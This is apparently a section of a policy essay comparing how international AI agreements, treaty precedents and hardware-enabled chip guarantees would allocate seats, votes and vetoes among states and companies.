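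Many of the states that had stayed away joined under the new rules. China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom served on the Council in its early years. But the 1994 agreement also removed limits on production, compulsory transfers of technology and the duty to help pay for the Authority's own mining company. Industrial states had objected to these provisions too, so their decision to join does not show how much the voting rules mattered.

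The United States signed the agreement and took a Council seat as a provisional member. Provisional membership had to end by November 1998, and the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, has never approved the convention. Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. That explanation is doubtful, because the chamber system came from a plan the Nixon administration proposed in 1970, according to the website UNCLOS Debate. The American government had obtained a reserved seat and a voting system it had suggested, but some senators still objected to international control over mining and to sharing the revenue from it.

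The Seabed Authority is stronger evidence against the claim that a larger say will bring a strong state in than against the claim that strong states compare an agreement with their outside option. The United States could stay outside without losing much, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law. Even members faced no hard test of compliance during the Authority's first three decades, when it supervised exploration and no commercial mining took place.

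### The IAEA Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not secretly building weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. Under its statute, the outgoing Board chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced member from each of the eight world regions not represented among the ten. This usually produces 13 members. A conference of all member states elects the other 22 by region.

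Technically advanced states therefore get a place on the Board but no extra votes. The statute also counts producing raw nuclear materials towards being advanced. An AI agency could copy this by counting the production of chip-making equipment, which would give the Netherlands a claim to a seat. Unlike the reserved seabed seat, these places can go to new states as technology spreads.

Politics can influence which countries the IAEA Board of Governors designates as the most advanced in nuclear technology. In 1977 the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt as the most advanced member in Africa, although South Africa had the larger nuclear industry. Most members wanted to isolate South Africa's apartheid government.

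The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members of the IAEA, and China joined in 1984. Their seats may have helped, but the three states also had little to fear from inspections. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states with a Security Council veto keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to open their weapons programmes to the agency. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but have never joined the treaty.

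The IAEA Board can still make a finding that a great power opposes. In June 2025 it declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against but had no veto. The Board had few penalties of its own, and stronger ones were left to the Security Council. An AI agency would have to make such findings about the United States or China themselves, whereas the IAEA has never had to enforce a limit on the weapons of any of the Security Council's five permanent members.

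## How AI agreements and proposals seat states and companies

Two detailed proposals set out how an agreement could bind the strongest AI states. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, with the United States and China in charge, to halt the race towards artificial superintelligence. Forethought's working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes instead that an American-led group of countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought modelled the project on Intelsat and calls it "Intelsat for AGI".

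Existing arrangements have much weaker powers. They include China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), two United Nations bodies, and the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by American companies.

| Design | Who sits | How it decides | Who can block | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China on the governing council | Consensus | Either of them | Duties under national law |
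| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding states, plus states that invest | Votes by equity | The United States, or any four founders on major decisions | Equity without votes |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, all member states in the Dialogue | Reports and discussion | No binding decisions to block | May take part in the Dialogue |
| WAICO | Any state its Council admits | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails | 13 of 38 members, if all vote | May give money |
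| White House Accord | The American government and companies | Voluntary commitments | Each company, for itself | Parties |

### Two seats for a ban

Any state could join MIRI's proposed treaty, but its Executive Council would start with two members. They would appoint the head of a technical body, approve inspections, and set and fund the budget. Every new decision would need the consent of both, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They could invite other parties to join their debates, but not to vote.

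The United States and China would also control training in other countries. A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. A Brazilian university training a medium-sized language model would therefore need permission from two foreign governments, while Brazil would have no say over American or Chinese runs.

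Scher and colleagues defend the two seats partly with estimates of how soon others could catch up. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. On these estimates, both countries are essential but not sufficient, since MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. To bring in other states, the draft would offer them security and access to permitted AI. It would deny advanced chips to states that stayed out, and its members could impose sanctions or disrupt dangerous projects, so most countries would be subject to rules they had no vote on.

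The Council could add members later. Scher and colleagues expect new members to be states with significant power or specific leverage over AI, but leave the choice to negotiation. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but because of its disputed status, they suggest that it accept the rules without becoming a party, as it has done with nuclear inspections. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of its founding group, to make Chinese participation more likely. Both proposals therefore deny Taiwan a seat that its leverage would justify, in order to satisfy a stronger state.

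Requiring consensus also makes it hard to tighten a limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit would produce a system that would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this progress, but they might fail.

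The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If the United States and China disagreed about the danger, the old limit would return. The draft could instead keep the lower limit until both governments rejected it. That would give the head of the technical body a great deal of power, since both governments must also agree to dismiss that person.

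The United States and China have already reached an understanding on AI without other states. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no inspections, and neither government gave up anything it was known to be building. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and propose building up to the treaty in stages.

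### A majority for the United States

Forethought would begin with nine founders. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States already share intelligence, while Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are important to the production of chips. Members would agree to train no frontier models for AI research outside the project. They would own it in these proportions:

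| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| The United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Shares for sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it does not train frontier models without permission and does not attack members. Votes are allocated by equity, though only countries can vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include when to deploy a system, when to release it publicly and which alignment targets to set (the goals and constraints that developers train into it).

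The founders' 67% is just above two-thirds, so they could pass anything if they all agreed. The 33% left for everyone else is just short of a blocking third, so China could buy all the shares on sale and still have no veto.

How much the two-thirds rule would restrain the United States depends on which shares carry votes. Many might not, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and the project would sell its shares in stages. It's also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, because the main proposal ties votes to equity, but the draft treaty text attached to it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

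| Shares that count towards the total | American share of the votes | What the United States needs to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All shares, including unsold ones | 52% | All eight other founders, or other shareholders with votes |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Nobody else |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | Nobody else |

In the last two rows, only the second test restrains the United States, which would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it. But the draft treaty text omits this test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could choose the alignment targets alone until other countries had bought more than 1% of the equity (second row) or more than 11% (third row). Sales to companies would not change this, because their shares carry no votes. The drafters of such a treaty would need to restore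 the founders' test and specify which shares count.

The 10% of equity set aside for countries in good standing is the most egalitarian part of the plan. Half of it is divided equally among them and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India would get about 0.91% of the total equity and Tuvalu about 0.026%. Per person, Tuvalu's share would still be more than 4,000 times India's, compared with 150,000 times if every country got an equal share. Much of the benefit would probably be financial, since only countries that supply more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board.

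### The feasibility defence

Forethought concedes that its group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that this choice may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI. It thinks the likely alternative is that the United States dominates AGI anyway, through private companies or a government project. It judges that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible, more prone to deadlock in the Security Council and likely to require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

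In return for sharing control, the United States would get partners who pay part of the cost, contribute skilled people and secure its supply of chips. The partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or build a rival system. Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the project would require so little of the United States.

This defence is reasonable for the American majority. If the United States would refuse anything less, and the partners' votes and the technical safeguards did restrain it somewhat, other countries could be better off than under American control alone. But it does not settle how the other 48% should be divided. The United States would keep its majority if countries in good standing received 20% instead of 10% and the project sold 13% instead of 23%.

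The change would cost the paying shareholders more, though, because those countries get their shares free. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the paying shareholders covered that in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about $650 billion instead of $578 billion. An American government might refuse to pay the extra $72 billion, but other rich founders could offer to cover it. The feasibility defence therefore needs evidence of what the United States would refuse, not only of how powerful it is.

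The two proposals also differ on what is politically necessary. MIRI gives China a veto. Forethought encourages China to join but does not make it a founder, because it presumes the United States would not accept that. The difference comes partly from their aims. A ban fails if any capable developer continues, so it needs China. A joint project to build AGI can start without China, provided its members have enough chips and stay ahead. China could still refuse to stop its own training, and Forethought acknowledges that leaving it out could lead to a race or to conflict. Leverage over an agreement therefore depends on the agreement's purpose, so ranking states by compute is not enough to determine who has it.

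### The United Nations bodies

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who began a three-year term on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). They serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. US nationals can therefore hold at most 5% of the places, however much compute the United States has. The General Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy.

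The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is open to every UN member state, and companies and civil society groups can take part. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the rules for both bodies, limited them to non-military AI, so a dangerous system in a defence ministry's data centre would fall outside their work.

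One argument for giving every state a seat is that earlier initiatives left many states out. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives, a figure Mills (2026) also reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. Only seven states took part in all seven initiatives. Most of the 118 were in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries.

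But equal seats have not produced agreement. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had proposed the draft, which supports the work of the panel and the Dialogue (РАПСИ, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). A Russian diplomat presented it as a vote for a digital future not dictated by a few countries and corporations (Алешин, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, 2026).

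The 79 supporters were about 41% of the UN's members. The draft passed because abstentions do not count, but under a two-thirds rule it would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast. Adopting an AI limit under a rule this lenient would be risky, because the states that opposed or ignored it could include most of those able to build the systems.

### China's organisation

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the agreement to create WAICO (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). By 9 November, the ministry counted 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 that had joined by an earlier date. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but not the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan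 or any member of the European Union. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's population, but the share is closer to 40% according to UN population figures.

At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). WAICO's formal rules come close to this. Any state may apply, and the Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 must attend, and if only 26 do, 18 votes could carry a decision. If all 38 voted, China would need 12 allies to block one.

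The organisation could start with only three members, because the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Magliveras worries that two of the three members could meet and one could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other abstained, because two-thirds of two votes means both. Even so, the early members could write procedures that later members would have to accept.

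China has thus accepted a body in which it has no veto and, once all the founders have joined, less than 3% of the votes. A realist can easily explain this, because WAICO can do little to restrain China. Its functions include training officials, matching suppliers with customers and coordinating technical standards for civilian AI. Magliveras lists no function that involves inspecting data centres or limiting training, and a member can leave with a year's notice. China also hosts the headquarters and has far more AI technology to offer than most other members. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be genuine pluralism or the adoption of Chinese standards.

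Magliveras thinks WAICO could still become important if it issued binding principles while UN talks continued. Those principles would bind only WAICO's members, and of these only China has a large share of the world's compute.

The United States' absence from WAICO and its opposition to the UN panel fit the realist prediction that equal seating drives away the strongest state. But American officials have objected to more than the voting rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Given that view, the United States might refuse to join a council even if it had 52% of the votes, so its refusal of equal seats is weak evidence that it would accept weighted ones.

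### Votes for companies

States hold all the votes in these treaties and organisations, although American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A realist who wants seats to match leverage has reason to object, because companies can delay compliance and understand their systems better than governments do. A council that ignored them might also write rules that nobody could carry out.

If companies had votes in proportion to their compute, the five largest owners, with 71% of the total, could together reach a two-thirds majority without any government. Their directors answer to shareholders, and the people who would bear the risks of an AI system can't elect or dismiss those directors. A company could also gain votes by buying several rivals. SpaceX, for example, would have acquired xAI's seat on such a council when it took over xAI.

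The best precedent for giving business a vote is the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, who vote independently. A new labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. If all 187 member states attended, employers would have 187 of 748 votes and would need 63 other votes to block a treaty.

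An employers' seat at the ILO differs from a seat for Google or OpenAI because the delegate speaks for a national organisation of employers and sits opposite a delegate chosen with the unions. An AI version would need someone to speak for the people exposed to the technology, and they have no organisation comparable to a trade union. ILO treaties also bind only the states that ratify them, so employers help write the rules but cannot impose them on any country. A vote on an AI council, by contrast, could change a training limit for everyone at once.

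The ILO's history also shows two risks of seating non-state delegates. The United States left in 1977 and returned in 1980. One of its complaints was that employers' and workers' delegates from communist countries were not independent of their governments. A council with company seats would face the same dispute over Chinese developers, and China could reasonably question the independence of American defence contractors. In bargaining, extra seats under one state's influence can raise that state's share, as they did when the compute-rich state obtained seats for five of its companies. In 2012, because of a dispute over the right to strike, the employers' group blocked the list of countries whose compliance a conference committee was due to examine, and the committee examined no individual cases that year. Developers with seats on an AI council could hold up inspections in the same way.

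### Equity, advice and duties

Forethought would let companies worth more than $1 trillion join its project as investors. They would share the profits but have no votes or board seats. Forethought expects this to raise money, make the plan more acceptable to business and keep control with governments.

Equity could also weaken the incentive to race. Suppose two companies compete for a winner-take-all prize of 100. Each gains by cutting corners if this improves its chance of winning. If each instead owns half of a joint project, it gets 50 whichever company does the work. However, both would still want the project to move fast if they cared more about profits than about the risk to everyone else.

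Shareholders without votes can still have influence. The project would hire one or more companies to develop its systems, and Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Governments would depend on the contractor for information about whether a system was safe, and if the contractor also owned shares, it would profit from an early release. Barring contractors from owning shares would help, as would having a different company test the system.

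A consultative role would let companies be heard without giving them a financial stake in the council's decisions. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, admits companies to its technical work, but only states vote on its treaties. An AI council could similarly be required to publish a proposed limit, hear from developers and explain any decision to reject their advice. Large companies might still dominate the consultation by supplying most of the experts. Paying independent researchers and representatives of poorer countries to take part would reduce that advantage.

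Scher and colleagues give companies only duties. States sign the treaty and then make their companies obey it. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention by passing a law in 1998, and for the Montreal Protocol by amending the Clean Air Act. Scher and colleagues add that the American government could take over private AI chips for public purposes if it paid fair compensation. Chemical companies have no vote under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though international inspectors visit their plants. The industry helped negotiators test the inspection procedures beforehand, so a treaty can impose duties on companies and also involve consulting them.

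Duties reach companies only through governments, which may enforce them badly. The Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, lets each party decide whether to apply its main obligations directly to private companies or address the risks they pose in other ways. When Magliveras wrote in August 2026, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and, by his account, none had ratified it. An agreement on dangerous AI would need the same limits for every developer, or companies would have reason to move to the most lenient country.

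A treaty seems able to get most of what it needs from companies by asking for their advice and imposing duties on them. Developers would contribute their knowledge, and governments, at least some of which voters can remove, would make the decisions.

### The White House Accord

The United States currently relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

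The six companies are five developers and one chip designer. They do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute. The selection makes some sense if the aim is to check the companies that build the most capable systems, but it leaves out cloud companies that could see and stop a suspicious training run.

In this arrangement, companies are themselves parties, and their consent matters more than it would under a treaty. A company that missed the December deadline would break a promise but face no legal penalty under the commitment itself. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client. The January standards could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to be independent and to report serious faults to the government.

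No foreign government or public has a seat, although a failure at one of these companies could harm people everywhere. The Accord could still help a later international agreement, because inspectors could build on the companies' safety teams and audit records, much as they would on national accounts of nuclear material. The signatures do not prove that companies need seats in such an agreement, because a government may ask for voluntary promises when it could have passed a law.

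### Whether a company's leverage survives regulation

A company's leverage over its own government depends on how much it would cost the government to overrule it. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government and one company's refusal would wreck it. If the government had no power over the company, it could face demands for concessions worth almost 10. If it could force the company to comply at a cost of 3 in compensation, court cases and lost growth, the company could demand at most 3. A believable threat by the company to move its best researchers abroad might raise that cost, and therefore the most it could demand, to 6.

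Governments have often restrained their own companies despite the cost. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to start. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, although ASML would profit from the sales. ASML's monopoly on these machines gives the Netherlands leverage that the company cannot freely use for itself.

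American policy on Nvidia is less one-sided. The government has restricted the company's sales to China for years, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let it sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had lobbied hard for access. The government had its own reasons to agree, including the money, so it is unclear how much the lobbying achieved, but the case suggests that a company can influence a rule that its government is fully able to enforce.

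An agreement would itself weaken one of the main threats companies can make, which is to move abroad. A developer could gain little by moving to a country that had accepted the same limits, and a country outside the agreement might be unable to buy enough chips. In the example, the cost of overruling the company would fall from 6 back to 3 once the likely host countries had joined. Companies would therefore have the most leverage during negotiations, which is also when they would ask for permanent seats.

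The remaining 3 could justify compensation or a slower timetable at home. The government would also consider it when deciding which international terms to accept, so the company's interests would already affect the treaty through its government's vote. Giving the company its own vote as well would count the same leverage twice.

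## Vetoes built into AI chips

Governments that sign a treaty still control the data centres it covers, so each can break the rules whenever it would benefit. The realist argument that strong states need terms good enough to keep them compliant relies on this. If AI chips could not run forbidden computations, cheating would be harder, and other states would have less need to offer strong states such terms. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on this technology, governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can ensure that no credible effort to flout them would succeed.

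### How the chips would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which davidad first proposed. ARIA paid for the study. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor, and everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could certify, for example, that a developer had used less than a given amount of compute to train a model, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

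States could use these flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in two ways. Under a verification-based agreement, the processor only certifies what the chip has done, and governments decide how to respond to violations. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the processor also blocks forbidden computations. It accepts new rules only if they carry the required cryptographic signatures, digital approvals that nobody can practically forge without the signer's secret key. The list of required signatures determines who has a seat and who has a veto.

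Nobody has built such a system. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed flexHEG verification as plausible but without a working prototype. It rated shared control of training runs, in which several parties must sign before a run can start, as speculative. Open questions included who should sign and what should happen if a signatory did not respond. Ansari cites an estimate that enforcement features of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly funded research programme to develop the technology.

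The closest proposal in American politics is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on whether exported AI chips had reached forbidden destinations. An industry group called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March would allow periodic inspections, which could give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrived. In November Congress was still considering adding the bill to its annual defence legislation. The bill would keep the rules under American control, but a shared ruleset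 needs chips whose rules no single government can change.

### Approvers

Aarne and Petrie start from a simple arrangement in which a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign every change to the rules. The factory would store the approvers' public keys in each guarantee processor so that the chip can check their signatures. Every approver would therefore have a veto, and a state without a key would have no direct say.

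Unanimity makes it hard for one government to use the rules for its own political ends, but it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk set the level of safety. Suppose three approvers would support a new restriction only if the yearly risk of catastrophe without it were above 1%, 2% and 5% respectively. If they all estimate the risk at 3%, two would sign and the third would block the restriction.

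Adding approvers makes this worse. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a sound restriction is unnecessary, three approvers will all sign it 73% of the time, but ten will all sign it only 35% of the time.

Smaller states might see little reason to join an agreement run by a few powerful ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these states could act as one collective approver. If the United States and China were the other two approvers, the group would have the same formal veto as each of them. It would still need its own rule for when to sign. If 150 states shared the group's key and a majority had to consent, any 75 of them could block a change, but no state could block one alone.

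The strongest states would probably prefer this to giving each of the 150 a separate veto. Separate vetoes would slow decisions and, as in the earlier bargaining examples, give the smaller states a much larger share of the gains.

### Expiry and extension

A signed restriction has no effect if chip owners never install it. Each version of the rules would therefore expire, perhaps after one month at first and after three months in later versions. A clock in the device would track the date, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a newer version before the current one expired.

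If the approvers could not agree on the next version, every chip under the agreement would stop working, so any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. The danger is greatest if an approver has secretly found a way round the restrictions on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current version without the others. But an approver could then sign a strict new version in public and secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in a hidden data centre. With three approvers, the choice is as follows:

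| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers needed to block it | Approvers needed to extend the old rules secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If an extension needs m signatures from n approvers, then n − m + 1 of them can block it and m can grant it secretly. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so making hostage-taking harder makes secret extensions easier.

Other safeguards could ease this trade-off. Chips could certify which version they were running, although a government might claim that some of its chips were missing. Each approver could keep its signing key in a device that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such a device to further research.

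The same arithmetic applies to operating licences, which a chip would need to renew regularly to keep working. If any one of five governments could issue the licence, all five would have to refuse before a chip shut down. If all five had to sign, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing.

### Votes instead of vetoes

The main alternative to approvers is to require k of n votes for a change. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes for themselves.

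A major state would want enough votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a change, but it takes one more. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 33 can't block it, because the others have the 67 they need. The state would need 34 votes, which would leave the others with 66.

At that threshold, no more than two states could each have a veto, since three would need 102 votes between them. Five states could each have a veto only if the threshold were at least 81, and at 81 they would hold all the votes. If votes were allocated by compute and China had ten, the threshold would have to be at least 91 for China to block a change alone.

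Company votes could change these calculations. A government with 25 votes would be nine short of a veto under the 67-vote rule, but three loyal companies with three votes each would make up the difference. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state that split its votes among several independent representatives would still press them to vote together.

If a state has no veto, the others could write rules aimed at it. They might slow down a type of chip that it alone uses, or restrict its models until it shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie add that a supermajority's power over a single state could also be useful for stopping that state from becoming dominant. States might accept this if they did not know which of them the rule would restrain. The United States has fairly good reason to expect that it would be the one restrained, so it would probably insist on a veto.

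### What happens when nobody agrees

Treaty drafters can choose a disagreement point, and chips could enforce it. If the rules expire before the approvers agree on new ones, the chips could lock, keep running under the old rules or switch to a baseline ruleset.

A baseline ruleset is a restrictive fallback that always permits some computing. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It could allow any computation on a small cluster of chips with a slow connection to the outside world, and allow larger clusters to run programs that authorities had signed as safe, such as an existing AI model with its safeguards in place. Most everyday services could then continue while research on more powerful systems stopped.

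Suppose the compute-rich state and the coalition are both approvers and are negotiating a new version of the rules that would be worth 100 units to them together. Under the old rules the state would get 40 and the coalition 10. A lockdown would cost the state 20 and the coalition 5, because the state's economy depends more on AI. Under the baseline, the coalition would still get 10, but the state would get only 20 because it could not develop new models. Nash's solution with equal weights then gives:

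| If the approvers do not agree | Disagreement point | State's share | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old rules continue | (40, 10) | 65 | 35 |
| The chips switch to the baseline | (20, 10) | 55 | 45 |
| The chips lock | (−20, −5) | 42.5 | 57.5 |

Each approver has one signature in every row, yet the state's share varies by more than 20 units because the fallback determines who loses less by waiting.

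If the old rules stay in force until every party approves new ones, a party that prefers the old rules can block change by doing nothing. That party is likely to be the leading developer. In this case, unanimity favours the most risk-tolerant approver.

When the chips lock, the government that can best do without them has the advantage. This could be a cautious government, a poor one with few AI services, or one that has secretly disabled its own restrictions. A threat to withhold approval is also easier to believe than a threat to cut off trade, because an approver can carry it out simply by not signing. Hospitals and power companies that rely on AI could suffer even if they had no part in the dispute.

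The baseline protects those users, so an approver can threaten only to stop frontier research. A country with no frontier developers could make that threat with little to lose and hold out for a share of the leader's technology. Aarne and Petrie note that major states would probably not accept a fallback that might keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

Some of this hostage-taking might be desirable. Aarne and Petrie discuss a system in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute. They would not expect blocs to do this often. The purpose would be to let lagging states make the leader slow down or share its technology. Such an agreement would give the weaker side new leverage, and the leader would know this before signing. In the realist argument, by contrast, leverage is something that states bring to the negotiations.

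Aarne and Petrie also suggest applying the veto only to chips for research and development, so that a deadlock would not interrupt AI services already in use. A similar division could make majority voting safer. A state that lost a vote could refuse the new rules and let its chips fall back to the baseline. Unlike most opt-outs from an AI limit, this would leave the state under stricter rules than before.

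A baseline would be hard to write well. Nobody could reliably force owners to update it, so any loophole could last as long as the chips. A model that looked safe when officials approved it could turn out to be dangerous years later. The agreement would also have to specify who may sign programs as safe, because a state that could approve its own programs could exempt itself from the rules.

### Easier compliance, harder entry

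In the earlier example of a race, the leader would join an agreement worth at least 1.08 to it, but would have a reason to cheat in secret unless the agreement was worth about 1.22. It would therefore join an agreement worth 1.15 and then break it. If its chips made secret cheating impossible, the same agreement would hold. Hardware enforcement could therefore spare the others from offering the extra 0.07 needed to raise 1.15 to 1.22, which weakens the realist case for rewarding strong states to keep them compliant.

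However, joining would become a bigger decision. Suppose the leader thinks there is an even chance that the agreement will be worth 1.3 to it and an even chance that later rules will reduce this to 0.8. Under an ordinary treaty, it could leave in the second case and still get 1.0 from a late start in the race, so it would expect 1.15 and join. If the chips prevented it from leaving, it would expect only 1.05 and stay out.

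A veto might bring the leader back. If it could block the harmful rules and keep the original ones, worth 1.1, it would expect 1.2. But a veto protects the leader only if the fallback when it refuses to sign is tolerable. If refusing would lock the chips, and a lockdown were worth 0.5 to the leader, it would do better to sign the harmful rules and accept 0.8. Strong states would therefore care about the fallback at least as much as the number of signatures. A sensible offer to a hesitant leader would combine a veto with an acceptable fallback.

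States could also join gradually. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner sets its chips to follow certain rules for a fixed period and cannot reverse this early. Two rivals could begin by committing a tenth of their chips for six months, then take turns adding more. Each could promise to renew well before its commitment expired, so that the other would have some warning of a refusal. This would limit the harm from a bad first agreement, but the rules would not cover most of the chips at the start.

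Verification alone would require even less of new members. Aarne and Petrie think that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable than ruleset-based ones, because if one state breaks a verification-based agreement, the others can respond in kind as soon as they notice. If a state finds a way around a shared ruleset, its rivals may need some time to remove the restrictions from their own chips, so the cheater could build up a larger lead.

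In the race example, cooperation was stable as long as cheating gave a state less than a 74% chance of winning. If cheating succeeded 60% of the time under verification and 80% under a ruleset, only the verification-based agreement would be stable. These percentages are invented, and a well-made ruleset could reverse them by making circumvention slow. Verification also leaves everyone with large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a very fast race could start if the agreement collapsed.

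### Exits that remain

Even a ruleset that worked perfectly would not bind every state permanently. A state able to make its own AI chips could leave over several years by again producing chips without guarantee processors. This would be less valuable than a sudden exit because the other states would have time to react. No state now has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could spread production so that no state or bloc could make these chips alone. The leading states might resist this because it would make them more dependent on their rivals.

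A state could also escape a veto by circumventing the chip's protection. Ansari thinks a state's laboratories could defeat the protection on individual chips but not practically on thousands, so the greater worry is a hidden weakness introduced during design or manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc would then have a safeguard against the other's tampering, and countries outside both could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude.

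A government could also seize foreign-owned data centres on its territory. Tamper protection might make the seized chips unusable, but a seized chip factory could supply new ones. Remote control over chips would also give governments a reason to build alternatives. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because it would give whoever controlled it a power that many states would find unacceptable.

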